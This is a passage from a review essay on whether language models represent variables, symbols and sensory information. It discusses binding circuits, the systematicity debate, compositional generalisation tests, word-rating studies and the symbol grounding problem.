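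They then trained a network without attention. It joined the embeddings of the whole prompt into one vector and passed this through four hidden layers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy.

This is good evidence that a network can represent the rule separately from the tokens without attention. But the intervention was broader than in the transformer, because this network has no separate vector for each position and the researchers had to change its entire hidden vector. They also don't know how the network turns the rule into an answer.

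A task about binding gave similar results. The networks read sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". (The experiments used arbitrary tokens.) Li and Webb swapped the average vectors for the first and second pairs at the final "Bob" and counted how often the answer changed to "friendly". It changed 100% of the time in both the transformer and the network without attention. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, the transformer's rate was 23%.

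Reserving tokens for one role had a weaker effect here. When every token was always an entity or always an attribute, the flip rate fell to 44% rather than zero. One likely reason is that a token's role isn't enough to solve the task. Even if "Bob" is always an entity, the network still has to identify which attribute belongs to Bob.

### What the small networks did not reproduce

Li and Webb's transformer developed three symbol abstraction heads in its first layer that behaved like those in Llama, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, it used a mechanism closer to a switch than to a pointer. At the final position, it kept the two candidate tokens in separate parts of the residual stream. Over several layers, it rotated these parts if the rule was ABA and left them alone if it was ABB, so the correct token always ended up in the part used to produce the output.

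Li and Webb used a probe to find the layers where the vectors stop encoding roles. They trained it on prompts with one rule to detect whether the first of the two tokens was the correct answer, then tested it on prompts with the other rule. If the vectors encode roles, the probe should always be wrong, because the first token is correct under ABA and incorrect under ABB. It was always wrong in the first five layers and always right from the eighth layer on, so those later layers encode the answer itself.

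Two networks can therefore have the same flip rate and accuracy but apply the rule in different ways. A high flip rate shows that a network represents which rule applies, but not that it has Llama's three-stage circuit. The results on diversity help explain how symbol abstraction heads develop, but they are not direct evidence of how the other two groups of heads develop in large models.

Li and Webb suspect that those groups require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this. Their prompts also contained only one example, so there was nothing to combine across examples. The single example can't be the whole reason, since Wessel found all three groups active in pretrained models after one example. However, those models had learned from text in which combining several examples is often useful.

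### How far does a two-rule task generalise?

To choose between ABA and ABB, a model only needs to determine whether to copy the first item or the second. Wessel compares the task to a table with three columns and a copy operation. Reasoning with variables usually involves more, such as applying one rule to the result of another.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 70B on two harder tasks. In one, the prompt shows "i j k" becoming "i j l" and "b c d" becoming "b c e", and the model has to change "w x y" in the same way. It solved 99% of these problems and 82% of problems in which the first letter moved back by one instead. The other task used pairs of synonyms or antonyms. The model gave the right word a higher score than one wrong word in 77% of synonym problems and 88% of antonym problems.

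The same three stages appeared in both tasks, but often in different heads. Scores for symbolic induction on ABA and ABB prompts correlated at 0.42 with scores on the letter problems. Within the word task, scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, so a head that was important for one relation tended not to be for the other. General machinery for variables would presumably use the same heads for both, so Llama seems to reuse the sequence of stages more than the heads that carry it out.

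The letter problems also required more than copying. After the retrieval heads fetched a letter, later feed-forward layers apparently changed it into the next or previous one. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that concept vectors in Llama-3.1 70B were stable across formats for "antonym" and "category" but not for "previous" or "next". The model can thus solve next-letter problems without a single stable concept vector for "next".

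Models can also learn richer patterns with ordinary induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial sequences with several levels of structure. Deleting the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance accuracy and severely impaired one with 3 billion. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), induction heads and function-vector heads both contributed when models learned tasks from a few examples, but deleting the function-vector heads did more damage in all three models tested. Success on a structured task is therefore weak evidence that a model computes with variables until researchers have checked which heads it uses.

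## Does symbol-like structure make a network a symbol system?

Llama-3.1 70B has attention heads that handle something like variables, and GPT-OSS stores sentences in a form close to a sum of fillers in roles. Researchers can accept both findings and still disagree about whether such models are symbol systems. Much of the disagreement dates to 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the project of explaining the mind as a neural network.

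### The argument from systematicity

The argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Symbol systems explain it. The two thoughts have the same parts in the same kind of structure, so a system that can build one can build the other.
4. A network whose representations lack such parts leaves it unexplained.
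5. A network whose representations have such parts, and whose processes operate on them, is just one way of building a symbol system.

*Systematicity redux* presents the result as a dilemma for connectionists. Either their networks fail as a theory of thought, or they implement a language of thought and so offer no alternative to it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate an unsystematic mind by imagining someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. This person might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have such gaps in their grammar, although they do in their vocabulary, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that animals are systematic too. It would be odd if an animal could learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger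 than a triangle but could never learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a code with a separate feature for each pair of filler and role, such as "John as agent" and "John as patient". If these features are unrelated, nothing explains why everyone who has one also has the other. McCoy and colleagues' tests with unseen pairs suggest that GPT-OSS does not rely only on such a code, at least outside arithmetic. Its representations therefore have more of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded than the networks they criticised did.

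### Why systematic behaviour is not enough

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbol system. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the difference between behaving systematically and implementing a symbol system with a language of only four sentences, for example "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bob", "Bob sees Ann" and "Bob sees Bob".

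Two names and one verb can form four sentences, and a network could store these as unrelated items and use them all perfectly. But if every speaker of the language has all four, a list doesn't explain why nobody has only three, while a grammar that builds them from the same names and verb does.

Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that this explanation has a limit, because someone could write a symbolic grammar in which only "Ann" can come first. They reply that such a grammar needs an extra restriction, whereas an ordinary symbol system is systematic by default.

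A connectionist could give a similar answer by appealing to training. Names occur in many positions in ordinary text, so a network that reuses one code for each name has less to learn. Li and Webb's small networks came to represent variables sooner when their training data was more varied. On this view, minds with strange gaps are rare because the experience that would produce them is rare. This explains systematicity but makes it depend on what the network has learned, while Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted it to follow from the design of the mind.

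*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) separates two requirements that Fodor and Pylyshyn set for a symbol system: compositional representations, and operations sensitive to the structure of those representations. The work on GPT-OSS is mainly evidence of compositional representations. Llama's three-stage circuit is evidence of structure-sensitive operations, but only for simple patterns.

### Soft constraints that look like rules

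Smolensky agreed that systematicity needs an explanation, but he denied that networks must either fail to explain it or merely implement a symbol system. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that what a symbolic theory treats as one symbol is, in a network, many "subsymbols", the activities of individual units. Rules are not applied to these subsymbols. The network satisfies many soft constraints at once, any of which others can outweigh, and the result can look like a hard rule.

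Suppose a network chooses between "is" and "are" by adding up votes. The subject has three votes, and each noun between the subject and the verb has one. If the subject is singular and two plural nouns follow it, "is" wins three votes to two, so the network appears to follow the rule that verbs agree with their subjects. If four plural nouns follow it, "are" wins four votes to three, and the network breaks the rule.

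A symbolic theory would probably attribute this error to something outside the rule, such as a lapse of memory. In Smolensky's account, the same process produces both the correct answers and the error. The smallest Pythia model seems to work roughly this way, since plural information from a nearby noun weakens its preference for a singular verb.

Smolensky meant tensor products to supply the structure such a network would need. Fodor was still arguing against this solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (Fodor, 1997). He and his allies objected that a tensor product only encodes its fillers, whereas a written sentence contains its words. In their view, a part has to be present to have effects, so parts that are only encoded can't explain anything.

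The successful edits to GPT-OSS weaken this objection because each changed only the code for one part of the input. A follower of Fodor could still reply that the whole vector is the cause and that the "part" exists only in the researcher's equation.

Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied instead, in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, that connectionists had been building structured representations into networks for years, so the dispute could not mainly be about whether representations have structure.

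### How well do networks handle new combinations?

Standard transformers are much better at using familiar words in new places than at producing new structures. Millière and Buckner report that these models score almost perfectly on artificial tests that recombine known words within known structures. But in 2022, Yao and Koller found that the models failed almost completely when a test sentence nested prepositional phrases more deeply than any training sentence. The models also failed when a prepositional phrase described the subject, if the training data had attached such phrases only to objects.

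Some of these failures may come from the notation the networks had to use for their answers. In 2024, Wu and colleagues removed accidental links between structure and position from the training data without changing its meaning, and transformers improved significantly. Ahuja and colleagues reported a clearer success in 2025. They trained models only on text in which subjects stood next to their verbs, and the models still chose the right verb form when many words came between subject and verb.

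Pretrained models also produce new structures. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a grammatical structure not found in its training data. Novelty alone proves little, because the full structure of a long sentence is very specific and an ungrammatical sentence would probably be new too. But GPT-2 mostly followed the rules of syntax.

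The most disputed results come from a small transformer that Lake and Baroni described in 2023 as meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained it on a large number of invented languages, each with four words for coloured discs and three words for operations. For each language, they gave the network some phrases with their meanings and had it interpret another phrase, without changing its weights. One colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, so the network had to combine it with the operations for the first time. Lake and Baroni reported that the network matched human accuracy, and that it reproduced typical human errors when they trained it partly on people's answers.

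Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. If "dax" means red and "fep" means blue, then "dax surround fep after fep thrice" means three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The invented language has its own words for "surround", "after" and "thrice".

The network gave this answer for only 46% of the possible pairings of words and meanings, or 70% if we also accept a second way of grouping the phrase. The colour should not matter, but the network was right 62% of the time when the new word meant green and only 16% when it meant yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%.

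Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this with "fep surround fep after fep thrice", which the network interpreted correctly in the original study. But the correct answer to that phrase is six blue discs, so a mistake in their order wouldn't show. The original success was therefore weaker evidence of the network's ability than it seemed, and the contrast is weaker evidence of inconsistency. In a broader test of 100 randomly generated phrases, the network interpreted 51 correctly under every pairing of words and meanings and 25 under none.

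The network's grasp of repetition is harder to defend. In training, every operation produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn a word that meant "repeat nine times", or even one that meant "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without fourfold repetition, it could not reliably repeat something four times. They expect people would manage this easily, but did not test this.

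Lake and Baroni also tested GPT-4, which scored 58% on their task. Goodale and Mascarenhas take this to suggest that training on a wide range of text does not by itself produce systematic behaviour. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its score is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

### Errors that people make too

Griffiths and colleagues say that current language models are generally not extremely sensitive to wording, but they cite cases in which misspellings, capital letters or a change of tone led models to answer dangerous requests unsafely. A misspelled request has the same meaning and grammar as the original, so a model that responded only to meaning and grammar would treat the two alike. Treating them differently is inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the model confuses who did what to whom.

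Beliefs can also distort judgments of logic, as two arguments of the same form illustrate:

- All citrus fruits contain acid. Lemons contain acid. So lemons are citrus fruits.
- All citrus fruits contain acid. Vinegar contains acid. So vinegar is a citrus fruit.

Both arguments are invalid, and a rule that ignored content would reject both. The first is more tempting because its conclusion is true. Griffiths and colleagues report that world knowledge interferes with how both people and language models judge validity. If such errors show that a model isn't a symbol system, they seem to show the same about people.

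Defenders of symbols can reply by distinguishing competence, what a system can do in principle, from performance on a given occasion. People lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, and linguists usually blame limited memory rather than grammar. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that similar limits may explain some of networks' failures on long inputs. But memory limits can't explain why Lake and Baroni's network couldn't learn "repeat once", which is easier to carry out than the repetitions it had learned.

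Griffiths and colleagues draw a different conclusion from human errors. People rely on shortcuts that depart from strict rules, and networks trained like Lake and Baroni's reproduce the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. This supports networks as models of human behaviour but leaves open Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why thought is systematic.

### Four positions

Defenders of implementation hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Their best evidence is that training produced something like variables in Llama and something like roles in GPT-OSS, though nobody designed the models to have them. But these structures are inexact. Some of the edits to GPT-OSS failed, and the heads that carry rules in Gemma and Qwen retain some information about particular tokens.

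Eliminativists would drop symbols from the theory. In 2010, McClelland and colleagues called symbolic theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". Neural networks without built-in symbols now lead in language, mathematics and programming, and an account of the underlying numbers could in principle explain a network's errors as well as its successes. But a description in terms of fillers and roles correctly predicts the effects of most edits to GPT-OSS's vectors, which a merely misleading description should not be able to do.

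Griffiths and colleagues use symbols to describe the problem and networks to describe how people and machines approximately solve it. They argue that behaviour once cited as evidence that people think in symbols, such as combining ideas in new ways, now also occurs in networks, so it can't show that human processing is symbolic. But the networks behave this way only after learning from language, computer code and other data that symbolic systems generated, so we still need symbols to explain what the networks are approximating.

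McCoy and colleagues also include symbols in their description of the processing. (McCoy is a co-author of both papers.) They defend what Smolensky's followers call limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit without reaching them. On this view, the internal structures are "neural symbols", which contribute to the processing but follow symbolic rules only approximately. The inexactness may be useful, because much of language is neither discrete nor fully regular, a point Boleda also makes. One weakness is that McCoy and colleagues don't commit to a particular limit. It could involve more training, larger networks or less noise, and each would lead to different predictions.

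### What would settle it

An experiment could test whether the inexactness matters. McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's vectors with exact sums of fillers in roles, and accuracy barely fell, but so far they have done this only on tasks that follow strict rules. Researchers could repeat the replacement on tasks that depend on shades of meaning, such as choosing between near-synonyms. If the model did just as well, the deviations from exact sums would be noise, which would favour implementation. A moderate loss of accuracy would favour neural symbols. If the model could barely do the tasks at all, the case for eliminativism would be stronger.

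A second experiment would test whether the structure extends beyond the training data. McCoy and colleagues illustrate the problem using word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word. Its vectors reportedly satisfied king − man + woman ≈ queen. But word2vec looks up each word in a table, so if "queen" had never appeared in training, its vector would have been arbitrary and the equation would have failed. The same could be true of a language model. To find out, researchers would have to leave certain pairs of words and roles out of a network's training, then check whether its vectors for those pairs still fit the formula. If they did, the structure could help explain why the network handles new sentences, but otherwise it would only summarise what the network had already learned.

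Part of the dispute is about what "symbol" means, so no such result would settle it completely. The overlapping vectors in GPT-OSS count as symbols if later processing only has to be able to recover each filler and its role, but not if symbols must be exact and separate.

Exactness is a poor criterion for a symbol system, because ordinary computers are inexact too. The voltages in a chip vary continuously, and engineers treat one range as 0 and another as 1. The chip can work as a symbol system because each step pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards its proper value, which stops errors from building up.

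The evidence is mixed on whether language models correct their representations in this way. Llama-3.1-8B increasingly treats a vector between two weekdays as one day or the other, but in LLaMA 30B a blend of two binding labels works as a label of its own.

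## What does a model trained only on text represent of sights, sounds and movement?

A model that has only read about lemons could still represent some information about how they look, taste and feel, even if its representation of "lemon" is symbol-like. Researchers have looked for this information in the ratings that models give to words, in their activation vectors for colour terms, and in what changes when a prompt tells a model to imagine a scene.

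### Rating words by sense and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on general properties, including valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting it is), concreteness and imageability (how easy it is to imagine). For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses (the usual five and interoception, the feeling of what is going on inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body.

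The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro nearly the same instructions as the human raters. Asking the model how much it experienced something through the senses or movement produced the reply that it had no body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience it. The researchers ran the task four times on each model.

The models ranked the words much as people did on most of the general properties, with correlations above 0.5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.90 and 0.93 for valence, 0.71 and 0.93 for concreteness, and both scored 0.64 for arousal. Correlations were significantly lower overall for the senses and movements, although GPT-4 reached 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm.

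People also disagree, which limits how well any model can match them. Xu and colleagues therefore compared how closely a model agreed with a person with how closely two people agreed. The table gives the difference in standard deviations for some dimensions. A positive number means the model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other.

| | GPT-3.5 (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | PaLM (text only) | Gemini (text and images) |
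|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Arousal | −0.48 | −0.46 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| Imageability | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Hand or arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| Foot or leg | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
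| Torso | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |

Testing four models on seven general properties gave 28 comparisons of this kind. In 16 of them, the researchers found no evidence that the model did worse than another person would. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movements, and all six of those involved GPT-4.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models resemble people less on the senses than on general properties, and least on movement. The gap between general properties and the senses is well supported, but whether movement is worse than the senses depends on the measure. In the comparison with individual people, both text-only models were further off on taste and smell than on any kind of movement.

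Xu and colleagues also applied representational similarity analysis, using six ratings per word for the senses and five for movements. For OpenAI's two models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for general properties, but 0.21 lower for movements. For Google's models, the match was more than 0.2 lower for both, with no significant difference between them.

### Did training on images help?

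To estimate what images contribute, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Gemini with PaLM. They first measured how visual each dimension is by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability, 0.62 for concreteness and 0.01 for taste. If training on images helps, GPT-4 and Gemini should improve most over GPT-3.5 and PaLM on the most visual dimensions.

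Differences in how visual the dimensions are accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides training on images, and the companies have not published enough detail for anyone to separate the effects of these differences, as the researchers acknowledge.

The results for taste cast doubt on whether training on images fully explains GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. In the comparison with individual people, the gap on taste fell from 2.79 for GPT-3.5 to 0.05 for GPT-4, although images have no flavour and ratings for taste are almost unrelated to ratings for sight. Gaps on different dimensions are not strictly comparable, but something other than images must have helped. A larger model trained on more text about food might have improved in the same way.

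Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later open model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this to support their conclusion that language models still do poorly on the finer sensory and motor features of words. But DeepSeek-V3 has no image input, so the result also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without it. The four main models all date from 2023, so the size of their gaps is a poor guide to how models perform in 2026.

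### What ratings can't reveal

Suppose a model rates lemons as something people experience strongly through smell. It could give the same rating by retrieving a stored, discrete fact about lemons, by working it out from many weak associations between words, or by partly re-creating a pattern that it also uses for other smells.

The question is also about people in general, so someone born without a sense of smell could answer it well from what others have said. The ratings are therefore a reasonable test of how much sensory information a model has picked up from text, but not of whether its internal representations are sensory in form. The similarity analysis has the same limit, because Xu and colleagues applied it to the ratings and not to the models' activation vectors.

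Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model can store sensory information without using it in its answer. Probes trained on people's ratings could check for this.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may write less about movements than about sights and sounds, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing movements that people often describe, such as kicking a ball, with ones they seldom mention, such as shifting their weight while standing in a queue. Models should do much better on kicking if the first explanation is right, and badly on both if the second is.

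### Colours without sight

In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared language models' activation vectors for colour terms with CIELAB, a system that gives each colour three coordinates so that colours that look alike are close together. In BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early transformers trained on text, terms for similar colours tended to produce similar vectors. The match was modest but statistically significant by both methods used (described in Williams, 2025, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*).

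Nobody has to see colours to reproduce some of this structure. Suppose a program only counts how often each colour word occurs near three other words, with these invented results:

| | "sea" | "leaf" | "fire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| green | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| red | 0 | 2 | 8 |

If we treat each row as a vector and scale it to length 1, the inner product of blue and green is 0.55, and that of blue and red is 0.03. The program places blue nearer to green than to red, as people do. It would get the same numbers if someone replaced each word with its own meaningless string.

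The structure of the program's colour vectors comes indirectly from vision, because people write about blue seas after seeing them. The vectors are therefore slightly modal by the criterion that a modal representation resembles a perceptual state, although each number in them is a count of words. The same would be true of a language model whose colour vectors came entirely from such statistics, whether it held them in a few units or many, and as discrete categories or a continuous range.

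Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born blind or partially sighted had concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people. Similar colour structure therefore does not prove that a representation is visual, since the studies found it even in people who had never seen colours.

Spatial terms raise the same issue. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025) cites a 2022 finding by Patel and Pavlick that text-only models could generalise concepts such as "left" and "right" well enough to reason about navigation. A model that can do this has learned how directions relate to one another, but it could use those relations without having anything like a view of the space.

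### Telling a model to see or hear

Wang and colleagues tried to bring out sensory information with a prompt, rather than measuring a fixed vector for each word. They gave text-only Qwen3 models a caption and told them to imagine seeing what it described, to imagine hearing it, or simply to continue. While each model wrote the next 128 tokens, they recorded its activation vectors at every layer and averaged them. They compared these averages with the vectors that DINOv2, a model trained only on images, produced for the captioned picture. For sounds, they used 975 captioned recordings and BEATs, a model trained only on audio.

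Their measure counts shared neighbours. For each of 1,024 captions, they listed the other captions whose vectors were closest, and did the same for the pictures. If three of a caption's ten nearest neighbours matched three of its picture's ten, that item scored 0.3. The overall score was the average across items.

Instructing Qwen3-32B to see brought its representations closer to the image model's and moved them away from the audio model's. Instructing it to hear did the opposite. One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", a rice dish. Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Thai dish, a Sri Lankan lizard and a Korean cultural centre. When told to see the dish, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings, and the nearest neighbours were other foods, such as pancakes with blackberries and spaghetti with pork.

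The cues improved the match only when the model generated text. When Wang and colleagues took the vectors from a single pass over the prompt, adding a cue made the match worse. The match also dropped significantly when they had the text rewritten without its sensory words. Adding ten random visual words to a caption made the match worse too, so the details have to suit the scene.

These controls show that Qwen3 encodes a good deal of information about how things look and sound. They fit less well with the idea that the cue switches on a visual form of representation. The averaged vectors come from a model processing its own description of an omelette, so we would expect them to resemble vectors for other descriptions of food. A further test would be to remove the cue and give the finished description to Qwen3 or another text-only model. If the match with the image model were just as good,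 the improvement would come from the words in the description.

Results from longer texts support this simpler explanation. After 256 tokens, either cue made the language model match both the image model and the audio model better than no cue did. Even an instruction to see therefore made it more similar to a model trained on sound. Wang and colleagues point out that sights and sounds occur together, so a visual description of a barking dog also contains information about the noise.

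Wang and colleagues also drew a line from the average vector under the hearing cue to the average under the seeing cue. Larger models separated the two conditions more clearly along this line. But some separation is inevitable along a line that joins the two averages. Texts about appearances also differ in topic from texts about sounds, so the line's direction could be as abstract as one that distinguishes law from medicine.

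Qwen3-14B answered yes-or-no questions about pictures after reading only captions that another model had written. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score slightly, from 64.78% to 67.14% over 2,334 questions. The same cue did not help with calculation or translation. It may help with pictures because the model spells out details that the caption only implies.

### Form is not reference

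Some philosophers argue that a model could represent every relation between colours and still represent nothing about the colours themselves. This objection is about reference, meaning what a representation stands for, which is independent of the representation's form. On Fodor's account, a person's symbol for lemon is amodal but refers to lemons. An image model trained only to compress pictures has a code closely tied to vision, but its states may stand for nothing beyond patterns of pixels.

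The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised the question in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his best-known illustration, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Harnad thought a computer program working with symbols was in the same position, and that its symbols had meaning only for the people who read them.

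Language models use vectors instead of symbols, but this doesn't obviously help them connect words with the things they refer to. In 2020, Bender and Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. It may produce a sensible message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal with one.

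Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only links one kind of representation to another. If the symbol for "lemon" gets its meaning from a stored image of a lemon, we still need to explain what makes the image stand for lemons. By this argument, even proof that a model has a modality-tied code would not show that the code refers to anything.

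### How text-trained vectors might refer

In a summary of the final 2026 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière propose two conditions for a system's state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

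They think that models trained on text can meet the first condition because what people write depends on what they perceive and do. If lemons were blue, people would write different sentences about them, and a model trained on those sentences would have different internal states. The model's connection to lemons depends on other people, as does most of what anyone knows about quarks or ancient cities.

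Their main argument for the second condition concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose human raters reward a model for saying that ripe lemons are yellow and penalise it for saying that they are blue. An internal state that helps the model answer correctly then survives because it carries information about lemons. Success in this training depends on what lemons are like, and not only on which words usually follow which.

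More tentatively, they argue that predicting text could be enough in some domains. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track where the pieces are, because these states help it predict the next move. Ordinary text, which includes mistakes and fiction, may not constrain a model in the same way.

On this view, neither cameras nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A language model that sends commands to a robot does not come to refer to new things just because the robot moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent robot models that learn from images, language and records of movement together. Training can then preserve an internal state because that state helps the robot change the world as intended.

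They also allow that a model's states might refer to things for which people have no concept. In that case, a probe trained on human categories such as "sour" or "yellow" could detect only something correlated with what the model represents.

### When does a matching structure count?

Williams approaches the problem through structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. Rats, for example, have brain cells that are active in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On some accounts, the rat uses this network as a map to find the shortest route.

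Structural matches are so common that a match alone is not enough for representation. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog's brain would not represent the asteroids. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations between the system's internal patterns, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the ones in the world.

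Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first requirement. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that models name a country's capital partly by adding a vector to the country's vector. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also tended to turn "China" into "Beijing", although adding it had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second requirement is harder to test because the statistics of text also reflect the world. A model's colour vectors might match real colours only because both match how people use colour words. Williams argues that if the model relies on those statistics, the match with real colours is a side effect and does not make the vectors represent those colours.

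To separate the two explanations, Williams looks for cases in which associations in text don't match the facts. Australia's capital is Canberra, but people probably mention Sydney more often alongside Australia. Researchers could adjust a model's activation vectors to fit either the true pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs that occur most often in text, and see which change improves the model's performance more. The same approach would work for colours if researchers found colour terms whose use in text is a poor guide to how similar the colours look.

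The test also requires a decision about what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people noticed. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task were to state facts, but right if it were to predict what people write. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, uses the model's training to decide which standard applies. Training on text alone rewards probable words, while fine-tuning with human ratings can reward true answers. A model trained on text alone might still represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting what people write.

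A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to the test Williams wants. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two language models. When they pushed a city's activation vector away from the right coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the vector towards the right coordinates helped only slightly. The models therefore seem to use something related to location. But the researchers did not try changing how well the vectors fit the statistics of text, so Williams considers the question open.

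### The case that models only borrow meaning

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models get round the grounding problem, rather than solve it, by using text that people have already grounded. The paper uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects connected by arrows, to compare two routes from a question to claims about the world.

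On the human route, a person consults written sources and interprets them. On the other route, the person writes a prompt, the model turns it into an output, and the person interprets that output. If h stands for the person's situation, including what they know and want to find out, the model's answer is sound when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

This means that every claim the person takes from the model's output is one an ideally informed person could also have drawn from reliable sources. If those sources place the Eiffel Tower in Paris and the model's output places it in Berlin, the output fails this condition, and Floridi and colleagues call it a hallucination.

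The diagram by Floridi and colleagues also has an arrow for experience, which leads directly from people to the world. The model has no such arrow, and its output connects to the world only through a person's interpretation. They conclude that the model picks up patterns in how people describe the world but has no access to the world itself.

The mathematics makes these assumptions explicit but doesn't show that they are true. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the condition for soundness and add an arrow from the world to the model that runs through human writing. Floridi and colleagues reject this because they think a model inherits the results of people's contact with the world without having any contact of its own.

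A person who has never been to Paris can still refer to the city after reading about it. Floridi and colleagues accept that people learn in this way, so learning from text can't by itself prevent reference. Their argument also depends on the claim that the reader must have direct experience of other things, such as streets and buildings, and must take part in a community whose members can ask one another for reasons. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of reference requires neither of these conditions.

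Floridi and colleagues set a standard that better sensors would not meet. They count photographs as representations made by people, and say that even a robot processes data from its sensors without experiencing anything. But the human brain also has access to light only through signals from the eyes. To exclude the robot, they have to explain why nerve signals can be part of an experience of the world when signals from a camera can't. They point to the richness of human perception and its ties to action and social life, but these are matters of degree, and some robots already have simple forms of perception tied to action.

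Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that reference is the kind of grounding that matters for language models, but considers the problem unsolved.

None of these positions depends on whether a model's representations are modality-tied. Suppose a text-only model's vector for "yellow" matched human colour perception exactly. Floridi and colleagues would say that the match came from human writing, Williams would ask whether the model's success depends on the match, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask whether training had preserved the vector because of the match.

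## Do different languages, images and sounds share one code?

If one network learns about apples from text and another learns about them from photographs, the two have no units in common. They can share a code only in the sense that they arrange things similarly, for example by both placing apples nearer to pears than to hammers. In a single model that takes in text, pictures and sound, the word "apple" and a photograph of an apple could also produce the same vector, activate the same units and have the same effect on later layers.

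Agreement between separate models therefore doesn't show that any one model has a common code. Both kinds of evidence help show whether codes are modality-tied, but they show little about whether the codes are discrete.

### Do separately trained models converge?

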